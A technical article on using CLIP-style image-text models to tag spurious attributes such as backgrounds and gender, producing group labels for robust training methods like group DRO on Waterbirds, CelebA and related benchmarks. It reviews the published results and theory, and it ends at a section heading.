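# Tagging spurious attributes with CLIP-style models to get group labels for robust training

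## Spurious attributes, groups and image-text models

A spurious attribute is a feature that correlates with the class label in the training data but does not define the class. Image classifiers often learn to rely on such features and then fail on images without the usual pairing. The standard remedies change how much each image counts in training, which requires knowing which images have the attribute. People can label every image, or a model trained on pictures and their captions can label them from a short description of the attribute. Using the model costs far less but introduces some errors.

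Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, is the usual test case. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it by pasting birds cut from one photo collection onto scenes from another. The task is to classify the birds as waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) or landbirds. The spurious attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). It has no bearing on what the bird is, but in the training set it matches the class for 95% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds.

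A group is the set of images that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that its 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, and they are small because they don't follow the usual link between class and background.

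### What ordinary training does with Waterbirds

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images. The technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its class label, $\theta$ the parameters of the network and $\ell$ the loss on one image. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in this way. It classified 97.0% of test images correctly on average, but only 63.7% in the group where it did worst. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, give nearly the same pair, 97.3% and 63.2%. The lower number is the worst-group accuracy:

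$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where $D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$ and $f(x)$ is the predicted class. Tossing a coin would score 50%. The weak spot is the group one would expect. Even under the more robust training described below, Sagawa and colleagues found waterbirds on land dragging the worst-group figure down.

The average barely reflects this, partly because of how Sagawa and colleagues compute it. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land and 642 on water, but they weight each group by its share of the training set, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2%. Misclassifying more than a third of the waterbirds on land therefore lowers average accuracy by less than half a point. A plain average over the same test images would fall by about four points.

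Other papers report different ERM figures for the same benchmark. *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of many training methods, reports 84.1% accuracy on average and 69.1% in the worst group. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) quotes 72.6% for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues got 21.3% for the worst group with a strong penalty on large network weights, and 6.7% when they stopped after a single pass through the data. The ERM score depends on the training set-up as much as on the data, so a method's gain over ERM means little unless both were trained for the same paper.

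The network relies on the background because a rule that looks only at the scene classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly. The other 240 contradict the rule, but a large network can memorize them individually. In its default set-up, the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy in every group but only 60.0% test accuracy on the worst group. With the training loss close to zero, further training could do little to make the network learn what a waterbird looks like.

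This shows that the background is enough, but not why a network would prefer it to the bird, which predicts the class better. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) traces the preference to simplicity. The paper studies linear classifiers fitted on a network's internal representation of each image. Standard training keeps the coefficients of such a classifier small, which the paper shows is equivalent to a penalty of $v_k^2/\lambda_k$ on using direction $k$ of the representation, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along that direction and $v_k$ measures how heavily the classifier uses it. The penalty is therefore small for directions along which the images vary a lot, and a background that fills most of the picture plausibly lies along one of them. When Holstege and colleagues rescaled the representation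 so that all directions had equal variance, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 13.5 percentage points. The same rescaling made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text benchmark whose spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word, so simplicity explains reliance on backgrounds better than reliance on spurious attributes in general.

### Two objectives that use group labels

The plainest remedy is group-balanced reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight however few images it has:

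$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

$G$ is the set of groups, $g_i$ is the group of image $i$, and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Image $i$ thus counts in proportion to $1/n_{g_i}$. On Waterbirds, one image of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 images of landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues get the same effect by sampling from each group with equal probability.

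Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average over groups with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g\in G}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises a group's weight according to that group's current loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the network with the image's gradient multiplied by its group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time. Unlike in reweighting, group size does not determine the weights, so weight shifts during training from a small group with low loss to a larger one with high loss.

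With true group labels, both methods work well. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%, and group DRO raised it to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell to 95.1% and 93.5%, respectively. But if the network fits every training image perfectly, the loss is near zero in every group, so the maximum loss is as uninformative as the mean. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under default settings. Group DRO reached 86.7% only after Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the penalty on large weights.

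Both formulas contain $g_i$ and $n_g$, so computing either one requires knowing the group of every training image, which means its class and its attribute value. The class label is already available because the classifier is trained on it, but the attribute label usually isn't. The attribute label is needed only during training, because it is used in the loss and not in the prediction. Nam and colleagues point out that attribute labels probably cost more than ordinary labels, because the annotator must understand the spurious attribute as well as the class.

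### The benchmarks

Ordinary datasets don't come with labels for spurious attributes, but researchers can test these methods on Waterbirds, because its makers chose the background of each image, and on CelebA, because each face is annotated with about 40 attributes.

In CelebA the classes are blond and not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Women make up 94% of the people with blond hair but about half of those without it. The only minority group is therefore blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The counts in the table come from *Mind the GAP*, except those in the MetaShift row.

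| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA: woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA: man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
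| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| MetaShift: all four groups | 2,276 | 349 | 874 |

The makers of Waterbirds built its images by pasting pictures together, which let them balance the validation and test sets within each class. Holstege and colleagues, however, use a version whose validation set is skewed too, with 13 waterbirds on land. CelebA's test set is not balanced in this way. Its worst-group accuracy is usually measured on 180 images of blond men, so a single image changes it by more than half a percentage point.

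MetaShift consists of real photographs with their original backgrounds. Liang and Zou (*MetaShift*, 2022) assembled it from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 images annotated with the objects in each picture and often the setting, such as indoors or outdoors. They sorted the images into 12,868 sets by class and context. Work on spurious attributes uses a small part of this. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with two classes, cat and dog. The cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the minority groups. The split sizes in the table come from *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), whose summary of the dataset gives totals but no counts by group. Liang and Zou also set another cat-and-dog task, which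 tests on 129 pictures of dogs on shelves, so two papers that report accuracy on MetaShift may not have measured the same thing.

### Inferring groups without labeling every image

Several methods find the minority groups through the mistakes of a first model. If ERM relies on the background, the images it misclassifies should mostly be those with misleading backgrounds. Just Train Twice (2021) trains an ordinary model briefly, then gives the training images it misclassifies more weight in training a second model. Learning from Failure (2020) deliberately makes the first model biased and gives more weight to images on which its loss is high. Correct-n-Contrast uses the first model's predictions in place of the attribute. In the comparison by Nam and colleagues, Just Train Twice reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, against 89.2% and 88.5% for group DRO with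 true labels. But it still needed group labels on the validation set to choose its settings, and with only 5% of those labels, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 76.0%.

Another method clusters images by the similarity of their internal representations and treats each cluster as one value of the attribute. Jiang and colleagues object that neither clusters nor mistakes target any particular attribute. A cluster may follow the background or the color of the bird, and nothing in the procedure favors either.

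A tagger trained on a few labeled images learns to predict the right attribute. Nam and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute from a small group-labeled set and from its own confident predictions on unlabeled images, then run group DRO on the resulting labels. This gave 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, level with group DRO on true labels. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set they still reached 88.9%, although the tagger had learned from just 58 labeled images, six of them from the smallest group, waterbirds on land. The validation set was balanced, however. Finding six such images in data with the training set's proportions would mean looking through about 500 pictures, so labeling would take more work than the figure of 58 suggests.

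### How CLIP classifies, and how it can tag

An image-text model can tag the spurious attribute without any labeled examples of it. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two encoders, one network for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers, or vectors, of the same length. CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text, mostly captions found on the internet. Training moved each image's vector toward that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. As a result, the vector for a picture of a gull at sea lies close to the vectors for sentences about gulls and about the sea.

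Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. To classify an image, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", passes the prompts through the text encoder and the image through the image encoder, and picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. This is zero-shot classification: the pretrained model works from the descriptions alone, with no labeled examples of the task. If probabilities are wanted, a softmax turns the similarities into numbers that sum to one:

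$$p(j\mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f_v(x), w_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\cos(f_v(x), w_k)/\tau\right)}$$

where $f_v(x)$ is the vector of the image, $w_j$ the vector of prompt $j$, and $\tau$ the temperature, a positive number that controls how extreme the probabilities are. It has no effect on which prompt comes out on top.

The prompts in this procedure need not name classes. Jiang and colleagues give CLIP one prompt for a bird in a forest and another for a bird on water, and the prompt nearer to the image supplies the attribute value, or tag. The class label is already known, so the tag completes the group, and it makes sense to use CLIP for tagging even where it would be a poor classifier. The larger of the two CLIP models they tested scored 84.0% on average and 43.2% in the worst group when classifying waterbirds and landbirds directly, so it is misled by backgrounds in the same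 way as a network trained on Waterbirds. Tagging makes some use of this sensitivity because CLIP now has to recognize the background, but tagging accuracy varies considerably between benchmarks.

Ghosal and Li tried such tags in 2023. Their main method trains a tagger on labeled images, but they also tested a zero-shot version whose tagger needs no group labels. Group DRO on the zero-shot tags reached 87.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% on true labels. Letting each image belong partly to two groups, according to the probability of each tag, narrowed the gap on Waterbirds. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, from early 2023, already includes comparison methods that use zero-shot predictions in place of group labels, following Zhang and Ré.

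## Deciding whether an attribute can be tagged from text

An image-text model can be a poor classifier and still tag attributes well. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities on the same data in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, and their results are the main reason to expect that text descriptions can replace attribute labels. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 for images, the larger of the two CLIP models that Jiang and colleagues tested, and Llama 2 with up to 13 billion parameters for text.

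On Waterbirds, they predicted the class by comparing each image with "This is the image of a waterbird" and "This is the image of a landbird". They predicted the background with "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest". The two text tasks were MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the class is the logical relation between two sentences. In CivilComments, the class is whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is the religion, race or gender it mentions. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

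| Task (class; attribute) | Class, average | Class, worst group | Attribute, average | Attribute, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird; background) | 92.0 | 59.4 | 96.3 | 90.6 |
| CelebA (hair color; gender) | 81.1 | 77.7 | 99.2 | 95.0 |
| CivilComments (toxicity; group mentioned) | 85.8 | 59.3 | 92.7 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI (relation; negation word) | 84.8 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 92.4 |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is 31 points higher when the prompts describe the background than when they describe the bird. The difference is 27 points on CivilComments, 17 on CelebA and 16 on MultiNLI. The worst-group figure matters most for tagging, because a tagger that fails on waterbirds on land would assign the wrong group to the images that robust training needs to find.

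The CelebA row shows the usual set-up, with hair color as the class, but the text of Setlur and colleagues' paper says the task is to predict gender, with hair color as the spurious attribute. The experiments almost certainly used hair color as the class, and the description swapped the two. CLIP recognizes gender almost perfectly (Jiang and colleagues measured 97.1% in the worst group), yet the class accuracy in this row is only 81.1% on average, while the attribute accuracy is 99.2%. Setlur and colleagues also list a rival training method at 84.6% in the worst group and 90.4% on average, exactly the figures that Jiang and colleagues give for a method trained to recognize blond hair.

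Jiang and colleagues made the same comparison with ViT-L/14 and their own prompts, and found a less consistent gap. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 43.2% for the class and 72.0% for the background. On CelebA, it was 82.9% for hair color and 97.1% for gender. On MetaShift the order reversed, with 90.8% for cat or dog and 85.3% for indoors or outdoors. Internet captions name cats and dogs very often, so CLIP recognizes them more easily than the setting. Low accuracy on the class is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tagging the attribute well.

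A published accuracy is weak evidence of how well a different set of prompts will work, even on the same benchmark. The two papers' accuracies for tagging Waterbirds backgrounds with the same CLIP architecture differ by almost 19 points. Jiang and colleagues wrote "in a forest" and "on water" where Setlur and colleagues wrote "in front of", so wording may account for much of the difference. Worst-group class accuracy on Waterbirds varies as widely. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.9% for ViT-L/14, compared with 59.4% and 43.2% in the other two papers.

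### Naming the attribute in the class prompt

Setlur and colleagues tested whether a model that recognizes the background can do without the training if the class prompt mentions the background. They tried this in two ways. In one, each prompt named a class and an attribute value, such as "This is the image of a waterbird in front of forest", and the prediction was the best match among the four combinations. Worst-group accuracy went from 59.4% to 57.4% on Waterbirds, from 77.7% to 78.5% on CelebA, from 59.3% to 54.3% on CivilComments and from 76.5% to 75.7% on MultiNLI. They report a change of under 1%, which is true only of CelebA and MultiNLI. They also don't say whether a prediction had to get both the class and the attribute right to count as correct. If it did, accuracy on the class alone was somewhat higher.

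Their other attempt told the model to ignore the attribute. This made little difference to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (61.4%) and MultiNLI (78.0%), and lowered it on CivilComments (52.8%). On CelebA it rose by nine points to 86.7%, although the paper's text reports no substantive effect. The CivilComments result is a weak test because the ordinary prompt already told Llama to disregard religion, race and gender, and the new version only added that it was not biased by them. CLIP can't follow instructions, and its text encoder treats a request to ignore the background as another sentence about backgrounds. The gain on CelebA may therefore come from the changed wording and not from its meaning.

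In a broader test, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared prompts that combine class and attribute with plain class prompts, using four datasets and several models. The combined prompts lowered worst-group accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons. On Waterbirds, it fell from 31.9% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 5.8% with ALIGN, a similar model from Google, but rose from 35.4% to 49.8% with CLIP's ResNet-50. Better class prompts can help without mentioning the attribute. *SAGE* (2025) searches a set of prompt templates for those that separate the classes most, and this improved worst-group accuracy on four datasets with five models. But none of these results suggest that a model that can tag the background can also be prompted to ignore it.

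### Whether larger models close the gap

Setlur and colleagues repeated their measurements with three CLIP models of increasing size on Waterbirds, and with eight Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the two text tasks. For each model, they compared average accuracy with the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. As the models grew, the gap shrank for the attribute but stayed the same or widened for the class.

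The larger CLIP models contained more usable information about the class. When Setlur and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image vectors with group DRO and true group labels, worst-group accuracy increased with model size on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The text prompts don't extract this information, which is a reason to train a classifier on the tags instead of waiting for a larger model.

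Three CLIP models are weak evidence for a claim about scale. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars, and its two spurious attributes are the background and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

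| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to be newer and to have more training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. Across 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so it is safer to say that size has no dependable effect there than that it does harm. This fits their breakdown by group, in which parameter count correlates at 0.52 with accuracy on cars whose background and neighboring object both match the class, but at only 0.16 where both conflict with it.

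Training data looks more promising. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% in the worst group on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. The design of the MobileCLIP2 models, which come from the same project as DFNDR-2B, may have contributed to this difference, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing it to filtering alone.

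Some recent models are still good zero-shot classifiers. A SigLIP model, from Google's CLIP-like family, scored 89.2% in the worst group on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The CelebA score is as good as group DRO usually achieves with true labels, so tagging may be unnecessary for a task like that. But it is hard to know which model to pick. Another model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy scored 31.2% on UrbanCars, and finding this out requires a test set with group labels. The study didn't measure how well the 194 models recognize the attributes themselves. The evidence that tagging improves with model size still comes from the few models Setlur and colleagues tested and from the small gains Jiang and colleagues saw between ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14. Those gains in worst-group accuracy were from 68.1% to 72.0% on Waterbirds, 95.8% to 97.1% on CelebA and 84.9% to 85.3% on MetaShift.

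### A model of why the attribute dominates

Setlur and colleagues explain the contrast with a simplified mathematical model of training on captions. The class $y$ and the attribute $c$ each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and they agree with probability $p$, which would be 0.95 for Waterbirds. An image has three parts:

$$x_r \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_r^2), \qquad x_c = c, \qquad x_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2 I)$$

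The robust feature $x_r$ depends only on the class, as a bird's shape does, but it contains noise, and $\sigma_r$ sets the noise level. The feature $x_c$ represents the attribute without noise. The remaining part, $x_n$, is noise unrelated to the class or the attribute.

There are four captions, all equally common. Two name a class ("waterbird", "landbird") and two name an attribute value ("water", "land"). Each caption is paired with images drawn at random from those it fits. If $p$ is close to 1, the images captioned "waterbird" and those captioned "water" are nearly the same collection.

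Training looks for an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\omega$ that minimize

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\left[\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\left(\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\right)^2\right]$$

In the first term, $x$ and $t$ are an image and its own caption, and the loss falls as their vectors align. In the second term, the image and caption are drawn independently, and the loss rises if their vectors align or oppose each other. This spectral contrastive loss differs from CLIP's training loss but has the same purpose, and it can be solved exactly.

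The loss favors image features that differ between captions and vary little among images with the same caption. The variance of the caption averages is $(1+(2p-1)^2)/2$ for both $x_r$ and $x_c$, or about 0.9 when $p$ is 0.95, but the total variance is 1 for $x_c$ and $1+\sigma_r^2$ for $x_r$. With $\sigma_r = 1$, the caption therefore accounts for 90% of the variance of the attribute feature and 45% of the variance of the robust feature. The image encoder relies more on the background as the bird's shape gets noisier.

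Theorem 4.2 gives the solution for linear encoders whose vectors have two coordinates. The text vectors turn out to be

$$\omega(t_{y,a}) = \omega(t_{c,a}) = (1, a), \qquad a \in \{+1,-1\}$$

where $t_{y,a}$ is the caption for class $a$ and $t_{c,a}$ the caption for attribute value $a$. "Waterbird" and "water" get the same vector. Since only the second coordinate distinguishes $+1$ from $-1$, a zero-shot prediction depends on the second coordinate of the image vector, which is

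$$\phi_2(x) = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+1}}\,x_r + \cos\theta\; x_c$$

The angle $\theta$ is of order $1/(p\sigma_r^2)$, so more noise in the robust feature, or a stronger correlation, shifts weight from $x_r$ to $x_c$.

Theorem 4.1 turns this into error rates in the worst group. If $\sigma_r$ is not too small, they are

$$\text{err}_{\text{class}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erfc}(-c_1 p\,\sigma_r), \qquad \text{err}_{\text{attribute}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erfc}(c_2 p\,\sigma_r)$$

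with positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The function erfc equals 1 at zero, approaches 2 for large negative inputs and approaches 0 for large positive ones. The class error is therefore above 50%, worse than tossing a coin, while the attribute error is below 50% and shrinks as $p$ or $\sigma_r$ grows.

These results hold for an unlimited supply of image-caption pairs, so under the theory, collecting more of the same data can't repair the classifier. But they depend on strong assumptions. The class and attribute must be as closely correlated in the pretraining data as in the task, which is plausible for gulls and the sea, but Setlur and colleagues did not measure this. The attribute must also be noise-free in the image. Because the theory assumes this visibility, it can't show that a given attribute will be easy to tag. It also leaves out model size, so it doesn't explain why larger models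 tag better.

If "waterbird" and "water" have the same text vector, the class predictor and the attribute predictor are the same function, and the proof treats them that way. Every correctly tagged image in a minority group would then get the wrong class. CLIP tags at least 90.6% of Waterbirds images correctly in every group, so its class accuracy in the minority groups could be no higher than about 9%, but Setlur and colleagues measured 59.4%. CLIP evidently distinguishes waterbirds from water to a considerable degree, and it has hundreds of coordinates with which to do so. The full theoretical solution in the appendix also has further coordinates that separate class captions from attribute captions. The theoretical model makes it plausible that CLIP learns the attribute from captions more readily than the class, but it greatly overstates the effect.

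### Four conditions for tagging

Text-based tagging works only if someone already suspects that the attribute is spurious, the attribute has a name and is visible in the image, and the image-text model learned to recognize it during pretraining.

A user has to suspect an attribute before tagging it, because a prompt can only detect what it describes. Setlur and colleagues assume that the user already knows the attribute and leave discovering it to future work. Some later methods search image captions for candidates. If a user tags the backgrounds in UrbanCars but doesn't think of the cows and traffic lights, the resulting groups will be balanced for background but not for those objects.

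The names have to distinguish the attribute's values. "Man" and "woman" work well enough for celebrity portraits, and the worst-group tagging accuracy on CelebA is at least 95% in both papers. "Land" covers forests, fields, beaches and streets, so the user has to decide which of these the images contain. For the groups mentioned in CivilComments, Setlur and colleagues asked separately about religion, race and gender and allowed "NA" as an answer, because many comments mention none of them and two opposing prompts would have forced every comment into one group or the other.

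An attribute can be easy to name but not visible in the image. A close-up of a cat, for example, may not show whether the cat is indoors or outdoors, which could be one reason why tagging on MetaShift reaches only about 85% in the worst group. The hospital that took an X-ray or the year of a photograph may correlate strongly with the class but leave no sign in the image that a caption would mention.

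The model's familiarity with an attribute is the hardest condition to judge in advance. Oceans and forests appear in internet captions far more often than surgical equipment does. A high score on natural photographs is therefore weak evidence that tagging will work on medical or satellite images.

### Chest drains, satellite images and texture

Chest drains meet the first three conditions but may not meet the fourth. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a drainage tube. Many X-rays labeled with the condition therefore already show a drain. A classifier that relies on the drain will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Researchers had known of this shortcut since at least 2020, but the images had no public drain labels.

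Setlur and colleagues tagged 2,400 images from the ChestX-ray14 collection with GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that takes images and text and replies in text. Their prompt was far longer than a CLIP caption. It gave other names for the drain, described where the tube enters the chest and which way it points, and asked the model to look for any tubes and state their positions before answering yes or no. They call the resulting dataset CXR-Drain. An ERM classifier trained on features from MedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images, scored 76.1% on average and 51.8% on the worst tagged group.

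The paper treats this gap as evidence that GPT-4V can detect drains, but it never compares the tags with a radiologist's labels. The gap alone is weak evidence. Each group combines a diagnosis with a tag, so a classifier that misses many cases of pneumothorax would do badly in some group even if the tags were random. The gap could also appear if the tags followed something related to drains, such as how ill the patient looks. Training on the tags raised worst-group accuracy to 68.6%, but GPT-4V's tags also defined the groups in that test. CXR-Drain shows that a detailed description can divide medical images into groups on which a classifier performs unequally, but how many of the tags are correct is unknown.

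In satellite images, the spurious attribute may be hard to see or unfamiliar to the model. FMoW contains satellite images in 62 classes of building and land use, and its usual spurious attribute is the region of the world, with five values. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested a zero-shot classifier that stores a small reference set of images for each group and lowers a group's similarity score when an image lies far from that group's reference images. They built the reference sets once from true attribute labels and once from attribute values that CLIP inferred from text. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, for CLIP ViT-L/14 and, on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, for BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical data.

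| Dataset | Plain zero-shot | True attribute labels | Attribute inferred from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 73.4 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| FMoW | 18.1 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 44.8 | 65.2 | 72.4 |

Using inferred values caused no loss on CelebA and a loss of less than four points on Waterbirds, although the loss was 11 points with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32. On FMoW, it eliminated almost the entire gain. This is consistent with CLIP being unable to identify a region from a view of its rooftops, but the evidence is indirect because Hasanebrahimi and colleagues don't report how many inferred values were correct. In the COVID-19 row, inferred values did better than true ones by only about two images, judging by the percentages, which fit groups of 23 and 29 images.

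Texture is difficult to tag from text because few words describe it. "Striped" and "furry" are common in captions, but the grain or contrast typical of one make of scanner has no everyday name. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues note that pneumonia classifiers have relied on hospital-specific markers in X-rays instead of signs of disease in the lungs. A prompt can describe such a marker if it is a printed letter in the corner of the image, but if it is a slight difference in how the whole image looks, a person may be able to point out examples without finding a phrase that CLIP can match to them.

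### Showing examples instead of describing them

When a text prompt doesn't work for an attribute, a small set of example images can replace it. Yang, Liu and colleagues call such a set a concept in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, and they call their method Concept DRO. The examples need not come from the training data or show anything related to the class. For Waterbirds, 50 pictures of forests and 50 of open water, all without birds, are enough.

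The method starts by training an ordinary ERM classifier on the task. Its internal representation is useful because it has picked up the spurious attribute. A linear classifier then learns to separate the representations of the two example sets, and the direction that separates them is the concept activation vector. Each training and validation image is scored by the cosine similarity between its representation and this vector. Yang and colleagues fit a mixture of two bell curves to the scores and tag each image according to the curve it is assigned to. Group DRO then trains on the resulting groups, and the same tags are used to choose the best version of the model, so the procedure never uses true group labels.

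Concept DRO's worst-group accuracy was 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO with true labels and 62.6% and 47.7% for ERM. Its tags were far from perfect, with an average precision of 76.3% and recall of 83.9% on Waterbirds, and 78.0% and 78.5% on CelebA. On a third task, handwritten digits whose color correlates with their class, Concept DRO reached 69.3%. GEORGE, which clusters the images without any examples, reached 76.4% there, so examples bring no advantage when the attribute forms obvious clusters.

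The number of examples matters little. Yang and colleagues' method beat GEORGE on Waterbirds and CelebA with only four images in total, and with 40 it came close to competitors that use group labels for validation. The choice of images matters much more, at least for backgrounds. Yang and colleagues generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and varied the prompts to imitate users who know more or less about the dataset. In this experiment, images taken from the benchmark itself gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA.

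| Example images | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, close to the dataset | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| Generated, somewhat close | 80.1 | 87.2 |
| Generated from generic prompts | 53.1 | 75.6 |

The Waterbirds column contradicts the paper's conclusion that the method is robust to the quality of the examples. Generic pictures of land and water gave a worse result than ERM, and the good result depended on knowing which kinds of land and water the dataset contains. A user can learn this by looking through some of the training images, but then it may be simpler to cut the examples out of those images than to generate them.

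Concept DRO takes its representation from a network trained on the task, so the attribute doesn't need to be familiar from internet captions. The method should therefore suit scanner grain or other medical details, provided that the ERM classifier has learned them. But Yang and colleagues tested it only on colors, backgrounds and gender, which all have common names, and they produced most of their examples by typing those names into an image generator. It is still untested on attributes that people can recognize but not describe.

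## Writing the prompts

A tag depends on which of two prompts is more similar to the image, so only the difference between the prompts matters. Let $\hat x$ be the image's vector and $w_1$ and $w_2$ the vectors of the two prompts, all scaled to length 1. Then

$$\cos(x,w_1)-\cos(x,w_2)=\hat x\cdot(w_1-w_2)$$

Whatever the two text vectors share cancels out. Any difference between the prompts affects the tag, including unintended ones such as an extra noun or a longer sentence. The prompts should therefore differ in the attribute and in as little else as possible.

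Setlur et al. and Jiang et al. wrote one short phrase for each attribute value. Three other papers use more elaborate prompts. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo et al., 2023) takes the names of the values from captions of images that a classifier gets wrong. Its method is called B2T, for Bias-to-Text. *Language-guided Detection and Mitigation of Unknown Dataset Bias* (Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki, 2024) uses GPT-4 to pick the names out of captions. The resulting training method is called Lg-DRO. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu et al., 2023) studies how well CLIP recognizes an attribute when the prompt also names the class. The table shows how each paper describes the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

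| Paper | Land | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | "Bird in front of a forest" | "Bird in front of water" |
| Jiang and colleagues | "a photo of a bird in a forest" | "a photo of a bird on water" |
| An and colleagues | "a photo of a {class}, on land" | "a photo of a {class}, on water" |
| Kim and colleagues | many templates with forest, woods, tree, branch | the same templates with ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake |
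| Zhao and colleagues | "a photo of a {class} in {name}" with forest, woods, rainforest, tree branch, tree | the same template with beach, lake, water, seagull, pond |

### Naming the two values

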